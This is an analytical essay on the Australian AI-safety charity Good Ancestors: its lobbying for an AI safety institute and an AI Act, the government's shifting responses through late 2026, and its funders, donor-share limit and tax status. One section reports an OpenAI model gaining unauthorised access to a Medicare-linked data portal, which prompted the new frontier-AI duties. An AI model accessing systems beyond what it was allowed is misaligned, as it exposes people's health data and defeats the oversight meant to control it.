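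The government also gave the institute work that the campaign had not emphasised. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the Australian Government's National AI Plan, says the institute will cover both "upstream" risks, which arise from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter AI in use. Saeri, the researcher who had supported the campaign's election scorecard, wanted the institute to focus on risks that could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The institute has so little money that any work on everyday problems leaves less for those risks.

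The institute did not get a general manager until around July 2026, about eight months after the announcement. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the appointment but argued that the institute lacked the resources to do everything expected of it and needed more independence and stronger powers.

### The guardrails disappear

The institute went ahead, but the campaign for an AI Act failed. In its update for Astral Codex Ten, Good Ancestors had said it expected "a likely Australian AI Act in 2025". Husic had led two and a half years of consultation on mandatory guardrails, during which the government acknowledged that existing laws were inadequate. According to Fraser, the proposal "evaporated" after Tim Ayres replaced Husic in May 2025.

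The National AI Plan of December 2025 instead made existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI. In February 2026 the government scrapped a planned AI expert body after spending 15 months and AUD 200,000 on it. In its April response to the Senate inquiry, the government repeated the plan's approach and said the AISI "will not be a regulator". Hunter Jay, director of the Sydney AI Safety Space, had also recommended an institute to the inquiry and was glad to get one. But Jay complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government was ignoring the two most important categories of AI risk.

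The charity also argued unsuccessfully to a Treasury review of consumer law that AI developers should bear the risks of harm from their systems, because the Australian businesses that use them often cannot manage those risks (Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*). The review found that consumers already had the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods, and identified only minor points to clarify.

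Good Ancestors then put more effort into security law. On 30 April 2026 it supported changes to the powers that let ministers give directions to operators of critical infrastructure. Its submission, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), called AI a national security threat and argued for reporting AI incidents. A separate submission, *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, asked the government to extend the critical infrastructure law, much as the charity had proposed in 2024. This was a sensible fallback, since ministers who had rejected a new AI law might still amend an existing security law.

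The government's next announcements contained little of what the charity wanted. The national AI framework that Albanese announced in July addressed copyright, education, the workforce and energy, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). A week later, several ministers published a joint list of AI safety priorities covering online harms, privacy, workplaces, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and automated decisions by government. Fraser pointed out that most of these were old policies the government had neglected, and none was mainly about catastrophic risk. Albanese was also setting up an Office of AI in his own department, but its powers and relationship to the AISI were unclear.

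Parliament created a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026 and gave the public until 14 September to make submissions. Critics objected in a petition hosted by the campaign group GetUp that this left only 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference. They also suspected that the major parties had already settled the findings. The committee questioned American AI executives, but Toby Walsh, a prominent AI academic, thought the questions should have been tougher. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied tougher questions himself.

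### The Medicare breach and the November proposals

By then the government had a much stronger reason to act. In June 2026 an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The software researcher Chetan Arora told The AIMN that news of the breach took about three months to reach the government and arrived in a generic inbox. The government ordered a rapid review in September.

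On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a law with a new regulator to enforce it. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the main duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia would be to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. Companies that failed to comply would face significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

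The table compares the charity's main requests on AI with the government's position in early December 2026.

| What Good Ancestors wanted | The government's position |
|---|---|
| An Australian AISI | Created, with a small budget |
| A dedicated AI Act with mandatory guardrails | Law promised, but only for frontier AI companies |
| Published safety frameworks | Disclosure promised |
| Incident reporting | Promised |
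| Stronger safeguards for open-weight models | Not among the duties reported in November |
| A crisis plan for AI incidents | Existing crisis framework applies; the government has said it will consider how AI fits |
| Developers to bear the risk of harm | Not adopted in the consumer law review |

The match is fairly close, and a law on frontier AI companies may do more than broad rules on high-risk uses to address the harms the charity fears most. Someone mainly worried about biased hiring software would find the broad rules more useful. The proposals also leave a gap that Good Ancestors had identified in the consumer law review, over who is legally responsible for what AI systems do. Geoff Webb, another academic quoted by The AIMN, wanted the government to clarify that developers and deployers are responsible.

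The breach explains the policy change better than lobbying does. Good Ancestors had been asking for binding rules for years, but the government was still relying on existing laws in April. It changed its position after a foreign company's AI got into a government system, and White describes the new duties as a response to that incident. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also points to wider unease after a series of hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

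Advocacy may still have affected what the government chose to do. Good Ancestors had made the case for incident reporting less than two months before the breach, so officials looking for a response already had a proposal to consider. The review also recommended that the government consider making companies report "misaligned behavior", a term from AI safety research rather than ordinary cyber security. Someone had brought the field's ideas to the reviewers, but it could as easily have been the AISI, an academic or OpenAI itself. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so Australian officials could have got the idea without Good Ancestors. Parliament has yet to pass the law, and companies will have a chance to weaken it.

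### A funder's assessment

In June 2025, Scott Alexander called the charity's Australian lobbying "one of my favorite projects" and found it "kind of crazy" that grants as small as his could have significant effects on national policy. But he wrote this five months before the government announced the institute, and he named no decision that the charity had already changed. His post printed each grantee's own account followed by his comments, and the mistaken claim about the Senate testimony appeared without a correction.

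Any funder of lobbying has the same difficulty. A lobbyist who is good at persuading politicians will probably write persuasive grant reports too. Even an honest lobbyist can overestimate their effect, because politicians are good at making visitors feel heard. A minister may take a meeting, praise a brief and say the ideas sound familiar with no intention of acting on them.

Better evidence would be an official saying that the charity had changed a decision, or a government document that adopted an unusual proposal of the charity's soon after receiving it. None of Good Ancestors' results has public evidence this strong. The case for some influence is strongest for the AISI, where the charity led a long campaign for a specific decision and got it, and weakest for the November proposals. The fund might be a better example than either if the charity named it and published the old and new rules.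 It could do this without revealing anything about its private conversations with ministers.

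## Who pays for Good Ancestors, and what limits its funding?

Good Ancestors depends mainly on overseas donors who already share its concern about AI. The largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. The charity has raised little from the Australian public, who can't claim a tax deduction for giving to it.

### The known grants

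Scott Alexander's programme, ACX Grants, gave Nathan Ashby a grant in 2021, then gave Greg Sadler $65,000 in 2024 and another $65,000 in 2025. The 2024 amount appears in Scene Wiki's *Good Ancestors*, an archive of passages from the blog.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gave $171,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that twelve evaluators estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator. The six in the main group recommended the whole $171,000. Two smaller groups, concerned with fairness and freedom, recommended nothing, as did a simulated evaluator that averaged the views of all twelve. Good Ancestors may have had a few enthusiasts on the panel rather than broad support, though a zero could also mean that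 the main group had already met the need. Alexander sat in the main group, so he had a say in two of the charity's sources of money, but his rating of it is not public.

Open Philanthropy's first grant paid for Chelsea Liang to work on Australian biosecurity policy as an employee of Good Ancestors. The grant is undated, but Liang had left by the time a Manifund donor mentioned her in 2023. Open Philanthropy's later grants were much larger and came from its AI programme.

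| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | ACX Grants | Not confirmed | Ashby's policy work | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2023 or earlier | Open Philanthropy | AUD 46,140 (about $31,099) | Liang's biosecurity work | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Manifund donors | About $15,100 | Keeping the charity open | Manifund |
| February 2024 | ACX Grants | $65,000 | Policy advocacy | Scene Wiki |
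| Late 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $171,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Probably 2024–25 | Open Philanthropy | About $582,000 over two years | Advocacy on catastrophic risk | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024–25 | UK AISI | Not published | Research on new AI risks | Good Ancestors |
| October 2025 | ACX Grants | $65,000 | Continued operation | Astral Codex Ten |

The list is probably incomplete. Pip Foweraker, for example, commented on the 2025 application that he had supported the charity privately, though he did not say whether he meant money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers a round worth about $34 million, does not list Good Ancestors, but the charity may not have applied. No grant from 2026 has been found either. Funders often announce grants months late, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the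 money has stopped. New grants matter because Open Philanthropy's two years of support probably end in late 2026 or 2027.

Open Philanthropy's description of the two later grants gives a total of $582,000, but its general list of grants gives $580,236, which is $1,764 less. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money and reported a single grant of $523,800, exactly 90% of $582,000. Good Ventures therefore probably paid for the larger grant, and another donor paid the remaining $58,200. A later version of the Good Ventures page lists the grant as $522,036, also $1,764 less. Neither funder explains the change, but a currency conversion would account for it, since the recipient is Australian.

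### The 2023 shortage

In 2023 Good Ancestors asked for $80,000 on Manifund and raised about $15,100. The full $80,000 would have covered about ten months of spending at that year's rate. It was worth about AUD 119,000 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for Liang's grant.

The donor who had consulted Liang gave $5,000, the last of a budget for grants through the platform. The donor thought that Australian policy was undervalued because most major donors live in Britain or the United States, and that a few people could achieve more in a smaller country. Sadler believed he could do more outside the public service than in it, and the donor thought that leaving him unfunded would set terrible incentives.

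The donor's main worry was that Good Ancestors would probably close anyway. A charity that needs $80,000 to survive may gain nothing from $5,000 if the rest never arrives, so each donor has a reason to wait for the others. The donor hoped that giving first would persuade other grantmakers to give too. The donor was also uneasy about backing another speculative project after already putting work and money into others.

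The charity's 2023 accounts show a much healthier financial position than its appeal suggests. CivicGraph's copy of the charity register data lists a surplus of AUD 549,000 and assets of AUD 700,000. Those assets would have covered nearly five years of spending at the 2023 rate, when the charity had one full-time-equivalent employee. With four staff at the same cost each, they would last about 14 months.

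The most likely explanation is that a large payment arrived after the appeal but before the accounting year ended. A funder may instead have restricted the money to a particular project, so the charity could not spend it on Sadler's salary. In either case, the threat of closure would have been real despite the surplus.

Most of the year's revenue has no identified source. The charity recorded only AUD 27,000 of its AUD 695,000 in revenue as donations, a little more than the Manifund gifts were worth. Even if Liang's grant fell in the same year, the two known sources account for only about AUD 69,000, a tenth of the total, which leaves about AUD 626,000 unexplained. Charities may report grants separately from donations, so the rest could be a large grant, but none of the larger grants in the table seems to be early enough. CivicGraph has no accounts for later years to compare with the grants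 from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

### The limit on any one donor

In its 2025 application, Good Ancestors said it did not want more than half its funding to come from a single donor. A donor who supplies most of a charity's income can force it to close by leaving, so staff may avoid upsetting that donor. Good Ancestors told small donors that, because of this limit, every dollar they gave "unlocks" more from larger funders.

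The largest donor may give at most half the total, so its contribution cannot exceed everyone else's combined. If the others give $200,000 and a large funder is willing to give $300,000, the charity can accept only $200,000 of it. If another donor then gives $65,000, the charity can accept $265,000 from the large funder, so its income grows by $130,000.

This works only while the large funder wants to give more than the limit allows. In the example, another $35,000 from small donors would raise the limit to the full $300,000, and further gifts would unlock nothing. Open Philanthropy could otherwise spend the unlocked money on a different AI safety group, so a donor who cares about AI safety in general should not count the second dollar as wholly new.

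Judging by the known grants, Good Ancestors may already have been over its limit. The published amounts for 2024 and 2025 total about $883,000, and 66% of that came from two Open Philanthropy grants. Even if only Good Ventures' part of those grants is counted, the share is 59%. To bring Open Philanthropy's share down to half, the charity would have needed about $281,000 from other sources on top of the $301,000 from Alexander's programme and Tallinn. The UK AISI's research funding and private gifts might have covered that, but those amounts are not public.

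If they did not cover it, the first $281,000 of new donations would only have brought the charity back to its own limit, without unlocking anything. The charity described the limit as a preference, not a fixed rule, so it may instead have accepted the excess. A small donor in 2025 could not tell which of these applied.

Tallinn's 2025 grant round did the same thing more clearly. Some applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund received part of their money as a pledge from Tallinn to add a stated amount for each outside dollar, up to a maximum. One aim was to make recipients more independent. Donors to those groups can look up the matching rate, but Good Ancestors has not said how much any large funder is waiting to give.

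### Why donations are not tax deductible

Australians can deduct a gift to a charity from their taxable income only if the charity is a deductible gift recipient (DGR). To be a DGR, a registered charity must also fit a category in tax law. According to Good Ancestors' *Donation FAQs*, charities that tackle existential risks or protect future generations do not qualify. The FAQs suggest that donors reduce their gift by the amount they would otherwise have claimed, so that they are no worse off.

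For a donor who pays 30% tax on extra income, a gift of AUD 1,000 to a DGR costs AUD 700 after the deduction. Gifts to Good Ancestors aren't deductible, so it would receive only AUD 700 for the same cost. The DGR therefore gets 43% more, and the difference is larger for donors with higher incomes, who tend to make the largest gifts.

The rule also cuts the charity off from much of Australia's organised philanthropy. Many wealthy families give through tax-advantaged private funds, which can generally give only to DGRs. In its 2025 application, Good Ancestors blamed its difficulty in raising money on charity law, a lack of major philanthropy in Australia and foreign funders' preference for their own countries. It warned that without enough public funding, key staff would spend more time fundraising while opportunities to change policy were brief. By then it expected to survive without the grant,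 but with reduced capacity.

Good Ancestors has campaigned to widen DGR status, including with Effective Altruism Australia on the philanthropy inquiry. In its final report, the Productivity Commission found that the DGR system was not fit for purpose and that its eligibility rules had "no coherent policy rationale". The Commission reasoned that all taxpayers in effect co-invest in charities through the deduction, so the system should support the activities likely to bring the greatest net benefit to the community. There is a good case that preventing catastrophes meets that test, since everyone benefits and nobody can charge for it, although a small lobbying charity would struggle to prove how much it had prevented.

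Good Ancestors told funders that it had secured recommendations in government reviews to extend tax-deductible donations to animal welfare and catastrophic risk reduction. It may well have helped get those causes considered, but it deserves little credit for the wider overhaul. Philanthropy Australia (2026), which represents the philanthropic sector, counts five major inquiries and reviews that recommended DGR reform as a priority. In its *Advocacy update* (2024), Philanthropy Australia said the Commission's report contained many of its own proposals. Alexander had already listed charitable tax deductions among the "significant victories" of Ashby's team in February 2024, five months before the Commission's final report became public.

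Seibert (2024), a former associate commissioner who co-wrote the report, had still not received a government response in November 2024, almost six months after ministers received it. On 26 February 2026 the government announced measures to increase the flow of money from giving funds and expand access to DGR status, according to Mondaq's *Government announces changes impacting private and public ancillary funds* (2026). The measures were not yet law. Philanthropy Australia continued to press for DGR reform. It doubted that a new minimum payout for giving funds would raise much, because about two-thirds of the public funds and half of the private ones had recently paid out more than 6% of their assets in a year.

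Good Ancestors has a direct financial interest in this reform. It has been fairly open about that, saying on its donation page that it hopes the rule will change. The 2025 application is less direct. It lists the tax recommendation as a policy success and charity law as an obstacle to fundraising, but does not connect the two. The reform would also help charities with no link to catastrophic risk, and Good Ancestors' financial interest does not make its case for the reform wrong. But wider DGR status would reduce catastrophic risk only indirectly, by bringing more money to groups such as Good Ancestors, so a funder should not value it in the same way as a new safety rule.

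### How independent is it?

Limiting each donor to half the budget does not protect Good Ancestors from several donors leaving for the same reason. Alexander, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy make their decisions separately, but they share a concern about catastrophic AI risk and fund many of the same organisations. Tallinn's 2024 round also supported Manifund, as well as ALLFED and Global Shield, where Sadler has had board or advisory roles. If these funders lost interest in Australia, or in AI policy generally, Good Ancestors could lose most of its known income at once.

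The funders' priorities may also affect what the charity works on. Open Philanthropy gave almost 19 times as much for the later advocacy, which it funded as AI work, as it gave for Liang's biosecurity project. That gives a small organisation a strong reason to concentrate on AI, which now takes up most of its effort. Still, the charity was already warning about rogue AI in 2023, before the largest known grants, so the funders probably found a group that agreed with them and helped it grow. They also left it some freedom, since Tallinn's grant was for general support and Open Philanthropy described its later grants broadly enough to cover pandemics as well as AI.

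Two of the donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies that an Australian AI Act would regulate. A suspicious reader could point out that the charity's proposed Act begins with safety documents that Anthropic already publishes, so the burden would fall more heavily on Anthropic's competitors, but Good Ancestors has also asked for stronger duties that would cost Anthropic money, including legal responsibility for harm. Its positions seem to reflect fear of the technology more than a wish to protect an investment in it.

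Funding from the UK AISI raises a smaller conflict of interest, because Good Ancestors accepted it for research while campaigning for Australia to create a similar institute. The charity disclosed the funding to prospective donors, and its campaign began before the 12-month period in which it reported the research. Even so, a minister who heard the charity praise the British model would have wanted to know about the funding.

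A broader objection to EA-funded AI advocacy is that a few rich donors can pay for the research, the public campaign and the lobbying on the same issue, which makes their concern look more widespread than it is. Another is that this advocacy may draw attention away from people AI is already harming, such as those who lose benefits or jobs through faulty automated decisions. The first objection could apply to Good Ancestors because it coordinates an open letter, surveys experts and takes the results to ministers.

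Good Ancestors' best reply is that the other side has far more money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can afford permanent lobbyists in Canberra, while nobody profits directly from preventing a catastrophe, so without donors of this kind the subject might have almost no paid advocates. Working with unions and church groups also gives the charity some support from people who don't depend on its funders. It has a weaker reply on disclosure. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and Alexander all announce their grants, but anyone trying to judge the charity's independence still cannot identify the source of most of its 2023 income.
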